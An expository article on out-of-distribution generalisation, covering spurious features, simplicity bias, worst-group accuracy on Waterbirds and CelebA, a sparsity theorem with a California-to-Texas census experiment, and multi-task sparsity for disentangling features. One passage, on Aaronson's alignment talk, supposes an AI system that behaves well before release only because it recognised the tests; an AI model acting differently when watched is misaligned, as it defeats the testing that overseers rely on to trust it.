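# Sparsity and diverse classifiers as ways to separate features and generalise beyond the training data

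## What goes wrong when training and test data differ

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" or "dog" to a photograph. Machine learning produces one by adjusting a model until its answers match the known labels of a set of examples. Doing well on inputs unlike those examples is called out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation. Classifiers often fail at this because they rely on an easy cue that happened to go with the right answer in the training examples. One proposed remedy is a sparsity penalty, which limits how many features of the input a prediction depends on. Another is diversification, which trains several classifiers and pushes them to rely on different features.

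Take a training set that contains only red squares, which carry the label 1, and blue circles, which carry the label 0. Shape predicts the label perfectly and so does colour. Now show the trained classifier a blue square. Going by shape the answer is 1, and going by colour it is 0. If shape and colour are the only things that vary, exactly four rules fit the training data:

| Answer 1 if the object is | Blue square | Red circle |
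|---|---|---|
| square | 1 | 0 |
| red | 0 | 1 |
| square or red | 1 | 1 |
| square and red | 0 | 0 |

Adding more red squares and blue circles will never eliminate any row. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) trace the difficulty to a riddle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Goodman defined "grue" as green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every green emerald seen so far is as much evidence that emeralds are grue as that they are green.

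### What ordinary training does with two good features

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), fits a model by minimising its average loss on the training data. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the model's answer departs from the correct label. For n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and model parameters θ, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, write the quantity to minimise as

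J(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ).

All four rules in the table get every training example right, so this average does not distinguish between them.

Suppose the classifier is meant to tell squares from circles. Shape is then the core feature, the property that determines the label both in training and in use. Colour is a spurious feature, because it predicts the label in training but may not do so elsewhere. Colour is also an example of an attribute, a property other than the label whose distribution may change between training and use. Nothing in the training set indicates which feature is core and which is spurious. The same examples could be used to train a classifier to sort objects by colour, and shape would then be the spurious feature.

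Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, ran an experiment very close to this one. They generated images of simple objects whose colour, shape, scale and orientation varied together, so that any one of the four was enough to get the label right. They then tested neural networks on images where these cues no longer varied together. The networks were right nearly every time when their answers were scored by colour. When the answers were scored by any other cue, two of the three network designs got 33.3%, which is chance with three labels. The third, a ResNet (a standard image network), picked up a little of the other cues. Ten runs from different random starting points gave much the same ranking of cues, and when the experimenters left colour out, the networks relied mainly on scale instead.

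This is called simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to rely on the easiest predictive feature and neglect harder ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) gave an early, stark demonstration in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They made images with a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other always paired a 1 with a truck. After training four standard image networks on these, they randomised either the digits or the photographs in the test images. Randomising the photographs made no difference to the predictions, while randomising the digits reduced them to chance. The photographs were learnable, since one of the four networks reached 95.4% on a version of the task with photographs alone.

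In a further test on artificial data, the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while the harder ones always did. The networks still used the simple feature, and their accuracy stayed at about 95%. Shah and colleagues also combined the predictions of several independently trained networks, but this did not help much because every network had learned to use the same simple feature. This is the main reason to think that networks need to be deliberately trained to differ.

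Shah and colleagues tested the networks of 2020 on data built to provoke the effect, and only conjectured that it holds widely. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a method that gets networks to use the photographs in the same digit-and-photograph images. However, *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes work in which Transformers, the design behind language models, still show the bias so strongly that researchers can construct noisy datasets on which the Transformers fail to learn.

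It would be a mistake to treat simplicity bias as a plain defect. A large body of work, which *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reviews, links it to the fact that neural networks generalise at all. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to account for both sides with one formula. They model a network as a compressor that picks the rule p with the smallest total cost,

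L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's errors cost. With little data the first term dominates and a cheap, rough rule wins. As N grows, a more complicated rule becomes worth its price if it predicts better. On coloured digits, the features that real networks used shifted with the amount of data in the way the formula predicts. Simplicity bias can therefore do harm, when the cheap rule is a background colour, or give protection, when the alternative is some elaborate cue peculiar to the training data.

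For the squares and circles, D in the formula is zero for both shape and colour, so the simpler rule wins at every N, however much data of the same kind is added.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

A group consists of all examples that share a label and an attribute value. The example has four groups: red squares, blue circles, blue squares and red circles. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. A classifier that uses only colour scores 100% on the two groups in the training data and 0% on the other two. Its average accuracy on data like the training set would not reveal this failure.

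Research on this problem often uses two image datasets, both in versions from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). One is Waterbirds, made by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the attribute is the background, either water or land. In training, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and only 56 show waterbirds on land. The test set splits each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds.

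CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the attribute is gender, recorded as male or female. Blond people make up 15% of the training examples, according to *Mind the GAP* (2024), and only 1,387 of the 162,770 examples are blond men.

When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network in the ordinary way, its accuracy on Waterbirds test images was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. The failures appeared only on new images, as the same networks classified almost every training image correctly, even in the rarest groups. Worst-group accuracy under ordinary training also depends heavily on tuning. On Waterbirds, it fell from 60.0% to 6.7% when training stopped after a single pass through the data, so a new method's large gain over this baseline may partly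 reflect how the baseline was tuned.

### Four ways the data can shift

A correlation between label and background is only one way for training data to mislead. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, describe an input x as a set of core features together with an attribute a, and use Bayes' theorem to split the probability of a label y into three factors:

P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y).

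They assume that the first factor, which concerns the core features, stays the same between training and use. The middle factor compares how often the attribute occurs with this label against how often it occurs at all, and the last is how common the label is. Skewed training data distort one or both of these, and from this Yang and colleagues derive four basic shifts. In terms of the example they look like this:

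| Shift | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | most squares are red, most circles blue | colour is unrelated to shape |
| Attribute imbalance | nearly everything is red, whatever its shape | red and blue are equally common |
| Class imbalance | squares far outnumber circles | squares and circles are equally common |
| Attribute generalisation | some colour never occurs | that colour occurs |

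Real datasets usually mix them. Yang and colleagues find the first three in Waterbirds, and both spurious correlation and class imbalance in CelebA. The distinction matters because the twenty training methods they compared improved results under spurious correlation and class imbalance but not under attribute generalisation.

### Rare groups and unseen groups

A training method can give more weight to a group that has 56 training examples. Sagawa and colleagues did this with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss instead of the average loss over all examples. With a single pass through the data, it reached 86.0% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 6.7% for ordinary training. Reweighting doesn't work for a group with no training examples, because that group has no training loss. Any accuracy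 on it has to come from what the model learned on other groups.

One reason a group can be unseen is that it combines known values in a new way. For example, the training set contains blue things and squares, but no blue squares. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Compositional Risk Minimization* by removing all waterbirds on land from the Waterbirds training set and keeping the other three groups. Their definition requires each individual attribute value in the test data to occur somewhere in training. The square-and-circle data are harder than their version of Waterbirds because two of the four combinations are missing instead of one.

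A green square has a new attribute value if no training example is green, so a classifier that depends on colour at all could give it any label. ImageNetBG, one of the datasets in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, similarly tests a classifier on objects against backgrounds that did not occur in training.

Test data can also contain new subtypes of a class. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) tests, for example, whether a model that has learned "dog" from poodles and terriers will recognise a Dalmatian. Human annotators lost little accuracy on such tests, while models trained in the ordinary way mostly lost more than 30%. The models' confidence also gives little warning of these errors. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026), the accuracy of a ResNet trained on 17 categories of living things fell from 89.2% on familiar subtypes to 56.8%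 on new ones, while its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 84.4%.

Yang and colleagues put all of these under attribute generalisation, although they concede that "attribute" is hard to define for subtypes. It seems better to keep them separate. A classifier that ignores colour will handle blue and green squares equally well, but ignoring the background helps much less with the Dalmatian, because the class itself looks different.

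### Disentanglement and the meanings of sparsity

A network receives pixels and computes an internal encoding from them, called its representation. The discussion so far has simplified this by treating "shape" and "colour" as if they were the network's inputs. In a disentangled representation, each coordinate tracks one underlying factor of variation. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses "disentangled" more loosely, for methods that separate spurious from general information inside a network, often by giving it two branches.

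Let s be 1 for a square and 0 for a circle, and let c be 1 for red and 0 for blue. The pair (s, c) is disentangled, while (s + c, s − c) carries the same information in entangled form. In the training data s always equals c, so s + c is either 2 or 0 and s − c is always 0. A classifier can therefore fit the training data perfectly using only s + c, a single coordinate that depends on both shape and colour. For a blue square, s + c is 1, halfway between the two values in the training data. The number of features a classifier uses thus depends on how the features are written down. Aaronson and colleagues make the same point about rotating the coordinates of the data.

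"Sparsity" has at least four meanings in this area. It can describe a single predictor, as when Aaronson and colleagues call a rule k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the n input features. When many tasks share one representation, sparsity can mean that each task uses few of the representation's coordinates, even if the tasks together use all of them. It can describe a network's activity, meaning that most internal units output zero on any given input and different inputs switch on different units. It can also mean that most of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, are zero.

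A classifier can easily have sparse weights without using few features, or use few features without having sparse weights. If someone deletes nine tenths of a colour classifier's weights and it works as before, it still classifies by colour. A rule that depends only on shape may need many weights to find edges and corners among the pixels. Evidence that sparse weights help on new data therefore doesn't show that using few features helps.

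A sparsity penalty on features pushes one model to use few of them, whereas diversification pushes a set of models to use many between them. Researchers propose both for the same failure, which arises because several rules fit the training data and ordinary training picks the easiest one. Sparsity removes rules that use more features than they need. In the square-and-circle example, it removes "square or red" and "square and red", which each need two features. The remaining rules use only shape or only colour, and counting features cannot decide between them because each uses one.

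Diversification is meant to keep both shape and colour as candidate rules. One method might train two heads, small classifiers on top of a shared representation, and penalise them for agreeing on blue squares and red circles. One head can then learn shape and the other colour, but "square or red" and "square and red" would disagree on those objects just as completely. Even if the heads do learn shape and colour, someone still has to pick the shape head, and the red squares and blue circles in the training data contain no information about which head to pick.

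## The case for classifiers that depend on few features

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains why Goodman's riddle about green and grue emeralds cannot be dismissed just because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. Call the date t, and let "bleen" mean the reverse of "grue", that is, blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so for that person the definition of "green" would mention a date. Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched, since people have relied on it in far more past predictions. Entrenchment describes how people choose between the two words, but it does not show that the choice will turn out right.

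Aaronson and colleagues assume that a learner receives the world already divided into features, such as what it sees and what it hears. Among the rules that fit the data, the learner should then prefer one that depends on as few features as possible. "All emeralds are green" involves only colour, whereas "all emeralds are grue" involves colour and date. They also give a machine-learning version of the puzzle, in which one classifier correctly tells cats from dogs and another gives the opposite answer whenever a particular pixel is red. The second classifier computes the XOR, or "exclusive or", of the correct answer and whether the pixel is red. If that pixel is never red in the training images, both classifiers fit them equally well.

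The argument depends heavily on its premise about which features the learner starts with. A learner whose senses reported "grue or bleen" and the date would need both features to express "green" but only one to express "grue", so sparsity would lead it to grue. Aaronson and colleagues take the right features as given.

Aaronson had already named sparsity as the likely key to the grue problem in the slides of his 2023 talk *Reform AI Alignment*. In a later talk, *Theory and AI Alignment*, he argued that AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, is a problem of OOD generalisation. An AI system may behave well in every test before its release because it is well disposed, or because it has recognised the tests. The test results fit both explanations, just as the same observations fit both green and grue.

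### The theorem

Suppose that each input has n features and that a true rule f gives every input its label, 0 or 1. The rule f is k-sparse, so it depends on at most k of the n features. A learner draws m labelled examples at random from a training distribution D and picks any k-sparse rule h that labels all of them correctly. Write Feat(f) and Feat(h) for the sets of features that the two rules depend on, and A for the two sets together:

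A = Feat(h) ∪ Feat(f).

Aaronson and colleagues prove that there is a constant C for which the following holds once

m ≥ C · [(d + k log n) / ε] · log(1/(δε)).

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, every such h agrees with f on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the inputs from any test distribution D′ that matches D on A. D′ matches D on A if the features in A take the same combinations of values in the same proportions under both distributions. The other features can change in any way.

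Here ε is the error the user will accept, and δ is the acceptable risk of drawing a misleading sample. The symbol d measures how flexible the rules on k features are. It is their VC dimension, the largest number of points that those rules can label in every possible way. If the features are yes-or-no questions and the learner may use any rule on k of them, d is 2ᵏ.

The number of examples a learner needs depends on the number of available features only through its logarithm, so irrelevant features add few examples. For three yes-or-no features out of a thousand, d + k log n is about 29 (with natural logarithms). For three out of a million, it is about 49. A thousandfold increase in the number of features to search through therefore less than doubles the number of examples needed.

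### Why it holds

The proof begins by bounding the VC dimension of the full set of rules the learner can choose from. There are at most nᵏ ways to pick the k features, and each choice gives a class of rules with VC dimension d. Aaronson and colleagues show that if M classes each have VC dimension at most d, their union has VC dimension at most 4d + 10 ln M. Suppose the union can label some set of q points in all 2^q ways. Then at least one of the M classes must produce at least 2^q/M of these labellings, which is impossible for a class of VC dimension at most d once q exceeds that bound. Replacing M with nᵏ gives 4d + 10k ln n, which explains the k log n term in the theorem.

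A rule that disagrees with f on more than a fraction ε of the training distribution has less than a (1 − ε)^m chance of fitting m random examples. A classic 1989 result by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth uses the VC dimension to extend this argument from one bad rule to all of them at once, even if there are infinitely many. So with enough examples, every k-sparse rule that fits the sample is nearly right on the training distribution.

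The last step extends this to the test distribution. Because h and f use only features in A, those features determine whether the two rules disagree on an input. If the features in A have the same joint distribution in training and test, the probability of disagreement is the same in both.

This step takes only a few lines of algebra, so the theorem is interesting mostly for its condition. The training and test distributions must match on more than the features in Feat(f), the ones that determine the label. Aaronson and colleagues show this with a small example in which the truth is f(x) = x₁ and a second feature x₂ is 0 throughout training. The rule h(x) = x₁ XOR x₂ then fits every training example. If x₂ is 1 throughout testing, h is wrong on every input, although the distribution of x₁ has not changed.

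The theorem applies to this h only for test distributions in which x₂ stays at 0. Each rule that fits the sample has its own family of safe test distributions. A sparser rule has a larger family because fewer features have to stay as they were, and for k-sparse rules that number is at most 2k. This is the argument for sparsity here, and it requires only that f itself is sparse, not that sparse rules are more probable in general. The learner can read off Feat(h) from the rule it has picked, but Feat(f) is unknown, so it cannot check the whole condition.

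### Whether networks ignore a frozen input anyway

Neural networks may avoid the XOR rule without any sparsity penalty. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) study what networks learn when an input never changes during training. They code each input as +1 or −1 and write every rule as a sum of products of inputs, so x₁ XOR x₂ becomes x₁x₂. If x₂ is always +1 in training, this product equals x₁ on all the training data. Abbe and colleagues prove that three simple kinds of model learn the rule with the least weight on products of many inputs, which here is x₁. In their experiments, some Transformers tended to do the same.

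However, dropping the frozen input can give the wrong rule. If the true rule is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄ and x₁ is always +1 in training, a network that drops x₁ learns x₂ + x₃x₄, which has the wrong sign when x₁ is −1. Some networks also keep frozen inputs. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes a Transformer that relied on five input bits even though they were constant in training. The paper's explanation is that a Transformer can represent "all the inputs are 1" more easily than "these particular inputs are 1". The simplest rule for a network to represent is therefore not always the one that uses the fewest features, so an explicit penalty on the number of features can still help.

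### When the distributions only overlap

Few real shifts leave the joint distribution of the relevant features exactly as it was. Aaronson and colleagues therefore prove a second version with a weaker condition. Take every event E that concerns only the features in A and has probability at least ε in use, and compare its probability in training with its probability in use:

ρ(ε) = inf { D_A(E) / D′_A(E) : D′_A(E) ≥ ε }.

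Here inf is the greatest lower bound, roughly the smallest value of the ratio. If this bound is at least r, the guarantee still holds, but rε replaces ε in the required number of examples. That number grows roughly in proportion to 1/r.

Suppose h and f together depend on shape and colour, and blue squares make up 1% of the training data but 25% of the data in use. The ratio in the bound for blue squares is then 0.04, so the learner needs at least 25 times as many examples as it would with perfect matching. If the training data contain no blue squares, the ratio is zero and no number of examples is enough.

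A further version allows for labels that no sparse rule fits perfectly. The error of h in use is then at most

(opt + λ)/r + ε,

where opt is the lowest training error of any k-sparse rule and λ is the smallest total of training error and test error that a single k-sparse rule can achieve. With opt at 0.02, λ at 0.05 and perfect matching, the bound is 7% plus ε. If r drops to 0.1, it becomes 70% plus ε, which is worse than guessing. The number of examples needed also grows faster, in proportion to 1/(r²ε²). For noisy data the theorem is therefore informative only when the overlap is good.

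### Few directions in place of few features

This argument depends on how the features are represented. It also fits photographs poorly, because almost any pixel can help identify a cat. If f depends on nearly every pixel, A is nearly the whole image, and the theorem covers only test images that resemble the training images in nearly every respect.

Aaronson and colleagues remove the dependence on coordinates by using rules of the form f(x) = g(Wx), where W is a matrix that turns the n inputs into k weighted sums, much as the first layer of a neural network does, and g is a rule that uses only those sums. They call such a rule a k-subspace junta. Rotating the coordinates changes W but not k. The proof of transfer is almost the same, except that A now stands for the subspace that the weighted sums of h and f together span.

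The extension needs many more examples than the sparse case. Aaronson and colleagues' bound on the VC dimension of the rules they consider grows in proportion to kn, compared with k log n in the sparse case. With k = 3 and n = 1,000, kn is 3,000 and k log n is about 21. They also show that growth in proportion to n is unavoidable, because rules that compare a single weighted sum with zero already have a VC dimension of n.

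Aaronson and colleagues also have to restrict g. Suppose g could be a function that outputs 1 when the whole-number part of its input is odd and 0 when it is even. By adjusting the weights that feed into it, a learner could make this single function fit any labels on an arbitrarily large set of points, so a good fit to the data doesn't show that the classifier will generalise. They exclude such cases by building g from a fixed number of polynomial thresholds, which still allows classifiers made from many standard neural networks.

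If we count directions instead of features, the rules "square", "red", "square or red" and "square and red" all tie in the squares and circles example. This is awkward because counting features had ruled out the last two. With s equal to 1 for a square and c equal to 1 for a red object, "square or red" is true when s + c exceeds 1/2, and "square and red" is true when it exceeds 3/2. Each rule therefore uses a single weighted sum, which counts as one direction, just as "square" and "red" do.

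### From California to Texas

Census data comes with ready-made features. Aaronson and colleagues used a task from *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), which uses US census surveys to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained on 2024 data from California and tested on data from Texas. They included only people in the 30 most common occupations in California, which left 81,451 Californians and 58,797 Texans.

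The dataset combined 29 survey variables and had a separate yes-or-no column for each possible answer to a categorical question, which made 711 columns. Only 287 of these came from the ten variables that Ding and colleagues had selected for predicting income. The others were included as possible distractions.

The model was logistic regression, which adds up the columns with a weight for each and turns the total into a probability. Aaronson and colleagues added an L1 penalty, a charge proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so a stronger penalty leaves fewer columns in use. They tried 17 strengths, each on five random splits of the Californian data. They scored the results by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on people above the income line and the accuracy on people below it. A selection of the averages shows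 the pattern:

| Columns with nonzero weight | California, held-out people | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 42 | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 164 | 87.6% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in Texas peaks at about 102 columns and is 9.5 points lower for the densest model, while accuracy in California barely changes after the peak. Californian data alone would therefore give no warning of the drop in Texas. Tuning the strength on California alone would still have lost little accuracy, because the model with the best Californian score, which uses 449 columns, is only about half a point below the best result in Texas.

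Most of the drop in Texas accuracy comes at the very end of the range. Accuracy falls 1.4 points as the number of columns rises from 102 to 604, and another 8 over the next hundred or so. Between the two weakest penalties, the average number of columns rises only from 700.6 to 701.8, yet accuracy falls from 79.0% to 77.3%. The number of columns cannot explain that last drop. A weaker L1 penalty also lets the weights grow larger, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

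The choice of columns may matter too. The variables that Ding and colleagues list include a person's state of residence, which is the same for everyone in the training data but never takes that value in the test data. A weight on that column would behave like the red pixel in the cat-or-dog example. The list also includes codes for local areas, which are unique only within a state, so a code that the model learned to associate with part of California could refer to an unrelated place in Texas. Aaronson and colleagues do not report which columns the dense models used. If columns like these caused the drop, the penalty had roughly the same effect as a careful analyst removing them by hand.

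Aaronson and colleagues measured how much the distribution of each column differs between the two states. The largest difference among the columns in use rises at around 100 columns, close to where accuracy in Texas starts to fall. They claim only that the experiment "illustrates an association between sparsity and OOD performance", because they measured one column at a time, whereas the theorem concerns joint distributions, and because nobody knows which features determine income.

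### When two sparse rules fit equally well

For the red squares and blue circles, n is 2 and k is 1. If shape is the core feature and the learner happens to pick the shape rule, A contains only shape. The guarantee then covers every test distribution with the same proportions of squares and circles, whatever their colours, including distributions with blue or even green squares. Reweighting the training examples cannot provide a guarantee for such unseen groups.

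If the learner picks the colour rule, A contains both shape and colour. The colour rule misclassifies every blue square and red circle. These have probability zero in training, so once they make up a fraction ε of the data the classifier is used on, the overlap is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Both rules are 1-sparse, so sparsity does not favour shape over colour, and neither does an L1 penalty. The two features always agree in training, so in a linear model with weights w_s for shape and w_c for colour, only the sum w_s + w_c affects the fit. If neither weight is negative, the L1 penalty also depends only on this sum, so it is the same whether the weight is all on shape, all on colour or split between them.

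Weight decay, a common technique that penalises the squares of the weights, is worse at producing sparse classifiers. The sum of squares is smallest when the weight is split evenly, so the model uses both features. Aaronson's slides list weight decay among the ways deep learning enforces sparsity, but here it has the opposite effect. Abbe and colleagues give a similar example in which two inputs are always equal in training and the true rule is their sum. By their measure of simplicity, the simplest rule adds both inputs rather than doubling one.

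A related theory has the same gap. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, prove that a learner with a penalty on complexity will recover the true rule if it is the simplest rule that fits. One version of their theorem requires the true rule to be simpler than every rival by a fixed margin. The other lets the margin shrink towards zero, but only for rivals close to the true rule. If complexity means the number of features, shape and colour violate both conditions, since they are equally simple and give opposite answers on blue squares.

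In their motivating experiment, Ge and colleagues trained an image generator on pictures of circles that differed in background, colour and size. The training set had one basic kind of picture and three others that each changed a single attribute. The generator correctly produced all four missing combinations. Each attribute had changed on its own in training, so no attribute was tied to another or could stand in for it.

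Sparsity can also favour a spurious feature outright, which is worse than a tie. If the label depends on three features together, but a single spurious feature matches it throughout training, the sparsest rule that fits uses the spurious feature, and training with a strong enough penalty will find that rule. How often this happens in practice depends on whether core features tend to take up more input features than spurious ones do. For example, a bird's shape may well be harder to sum up in one number than the colour of the background.

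The noise-free theorem leaves this gap open only when the correlation is perfect. In Waterbirds, 5% of the training birds appear on the wrong background, so a rule that uses only the background does not fit the sample, and the theorem does not cover it. When a training set has no such exceptions, its labels contain nothing that favours shape over colour. Labels for other tasks on the same objects could supply the missing information if some of those tasks depended on shape alone and others on colour alone.

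## The case for sparsity across tasks as a way to separate features

In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2023), Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues prove that labels for many tasks on the same images can reveal the factors of variation behind the pixels, provided that each task depends on only a few factors and that these factors differ enough from task to task. This result would fill a gap in the argument of Aaronson and colleagues, who take the right features as given.

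In this method, all the tasks share one representation f(x) of each image x. Each task t has its own linear head, a list of weights wₜ, which predicts the task's label from the weighted sum wₜ · f(x). The aim is a representation whose coordinates are the true factors, up to order and scale. Labels cannot determine the order or scale, because swapping two coordinates along with their weights, or doubling a coordinate and halving its weight, leaves every prediction unchanged.

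Ordinary training does not single out one set of coordinates, because the heads can undo any invertible linear mix of them, leaving the best fit's predictions unchanged. A penalty on the heads can favour one set over the others.

### What a rotated representation costs

Take two factors, shape s and colour c, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and a task whose label is simply s. With the representation (s, c), the head needs the weights (1, 0). Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives

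u = (s + c)/√2 and v = (s − c)/√2.

Shape is now 0.71u + 0.71v, so the head needs two weights instead of one:

| Representation | Weights for the shape task | L1 cost (sum of absolute values) | L2 cost (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (s, c) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (u, v) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1 |

The L2 penalty is the same for both, so only the L1 penalty favours the separated features. The colour task has the same penalties as the shape task. But for a task whose label is u, the L1 penalty is 1.41 with separated features and 1 with rotated ones. If most tasks depended equally on shape and colour, the L1 penalty would favour the rotated features. The method therefore works only if each real task tends to depend on few factors.

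Lachapelle and colleagues tested the benefit of separated features in a simulation with 100 correlated factors, of which only 5% affected the label. They fitted linear heads, with either an L1 or an L2 penalty, to the factors themselves and to a random rotation of them. With 25 training examples, the L1 head on the separated factors reached an R² (the share of the label's variation that the predictions explain) above 0.5, while the other three combinations stayed near zero. The L1 head needed 50 examples to reach its best performance on the separated factors and 150 on the rotated ones. The L2 head did equally well on both.

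The advantage shrank as more of the factors affected the label, and with enough examples all four combinations performed about equally well. The test data came from the same distribution as the training data, so the simulation shows that separated features let a sparse head learn from fewer examples, but not that they help it generalise to a different distribution.

### Learning the representation and the heads together

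To obtain separated features in the first place, Lachapelle and colleagues train at two levels. At the inner level, each task fits its own head to the current representation under an L1 penalty of strength λ:

wₜ = the w that minimises (average loss on task t) + λ‖w‖₁.

At the outer level, training adjusts the representation to reduce the total loss of these heads. The outer loss contains no penalty, but it is still lower for separated features because the penalty makes the heads fit worse on mixed ones. Suppose s and c are uncorrelated, the loss is half the mean squared error, and λ is 0.1. The best head for the shape task then has a weight of 0.9 on s in the separated representation, and 0.61 on each of u and v in the rotated one. The mean squared error is 0.01 with the separated representation and 0.02 with the rotated one.

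The network could avoid the penalty by making all its coordinates larger, which would allow smaller weights in the heads. Lachapelle and colleagues prevent this by normalising each coordinate.

Their theorem concerns an idealised version with unlimited data and infinitely many tasks. It replaces the L1 penalty with a strict limit, under which each head may have no more nonzero weights than the true rule for its task. A representation that minimises the loss under this limit must consist of the true factors, up to order and scale, if five conditions hold:

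| Condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Different outputs of a head imply different distributions of labels | two outputs lead to exactly the same labels |
| No factor is an exact weighted sum of the others throughout the data | shape and colour always agree |
| The tasks' weights span all the factors | no task depends on colour |
| Tasks that depend on the same factors weigh them in varied ways | every task on shape and colour weighs them equally |
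| For any two factors, some task depends on the first and not the second | every task that depends on colour also depends on shape |

The proof first uses the first three conditions to show that, if the heads fit every task perfectly, the learned representation must be an invertible linear mix of the true factors. Each factor is then a weighted sum of learned coordinates, and a task has to use every coordinate that goes into any of its factors. Because the mix is invertible, each factor can be matched with a different one of the coordinates that go into it. Every task that depends on shape, for example, must use shape's coordinate, and the limit on nonzero weights prevents any other task from using it. If that coordinate also went into colour, a task that depends on colour but not shape would have to use it too. The last condition guarantees that such a task exists, so shape's coordinate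 goes into shape alone.

The fourth condition rules out coincidental cancellations. Lachapelle and colleagues give a counterexample with three factors, in which every task adds two of them with equal weights. They construct a mixed representation on which each task still needs only two nonzero weights, because the third cancels out. With only these tasks, the theorem's criterion cannot distinguish the mixed representation from the true factors.

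The last condition is easier to meet than it may look. If each task depends on each of m factors independently with probability p, the chance that T tasks fail to meet it is at most

m(m − 1)(1 − p(1 − p))ᵀ.

With six factors and p at one half, 30 tasks reduce this to about 0.5%. Real tasks are unlikely to be so independent, though, because some properties of a thing matter together in almost every question people ask about it.

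Suppose that some tasks depend on shape alone, but every task that depends on colour also depends on shape. One learned coordinate will still represent only shape, but the other may mix colour and shape, because the colour tasks also use the shape coordinate and can use it to correct for the mixture. *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2022) works out this kind of partial separation for a related problem, in which actions change the factors over time. In that setting, a true factor does not depend on the learned version of another factor if some action affects the first but not the second.

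### What the theorem means for unseen groups

The training set of red squares and blue circles fails the second condition because shape and colour are perfectly correlated. Adding some blue squares would be enough to meet it. The theorem does not require the factors to be statistically independent, so shape and colour can be strongly correlated as long as the correlation is not perfect.

However, the guarantee covers only the kinds of image that occur in training. If red circles never occur, a network could encode all the other images correctly and still encode a red circle arbitrarily. Shape and colour can also become correlated again, even with a perfectly disentangled representation, if the examples for a new task are all red squares and blue circles.

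Lachapelle and colleagues tested the method on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated images of an object in a room. The images vary in six factors: the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and orientation. Each task used 50 images and a random selection of the factors. Each image's label was a weighted sum of the selected factors, plus some noise. They measured separation by matching each learned coordinate with a different true factor and averaging the strength of the correlations, so a perfect score is 1.

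With uncorrelated factors, L1 heads scored 0.99 and training without a penalty scored 0.63. When the factors had a correlation of 0.9, L1 heads scored 0.96 and L2 heads scored 0.79. Except under very strong penalties, a linear formula could recover the factors from any of these representations, so the L2 representations contained the factors but mixed them together. The L1 method also worked on tasks in which every factor had some effect but many effects were small. It did poorly, and worse than L2 heads, when every task depended strongly on all six factors.

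These scores use the best penalty strength for each method, and finding it required knowing the true factors. Lachapelle and colleagues point out that accuracy on held-out data cannot be used to choose the penalty strength, since mixed and separated representations can predict equally well. A practitioner who doesn't know the factors has only less reliable ways to choose it.

### Why sparsity needs sharing

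The theorem assumes that the representation has as many coordinates as there are factors, but in practice nobody knows how many factors there are. *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning* (Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues, 2023) addresses the case where the representation has too many coordinates. Suppose it contains two copies of shape, and two tasks each need shape with a weight of 1. The total L1 penalty is 2 whether the tasks use the same copy or different ones, so sparsity alone does not prevent duplicates.

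Fumero and colleagues add a second penalty that rewards tasks for using the same features. If q_m is the share of all the heads' absolute weight that falls on feature m, the full penalty is

α × (average absolute weight) + β × H, where H = −Σ_m q_m log q_m.

H is the entropy of the shares, a measure of how widely the heads spread their weight. In the example, H is 0 if both tasks use the same copy of shape, and log 2 (about 0.69) if they use different copies. The strengths α and β control sparsity and sharing.

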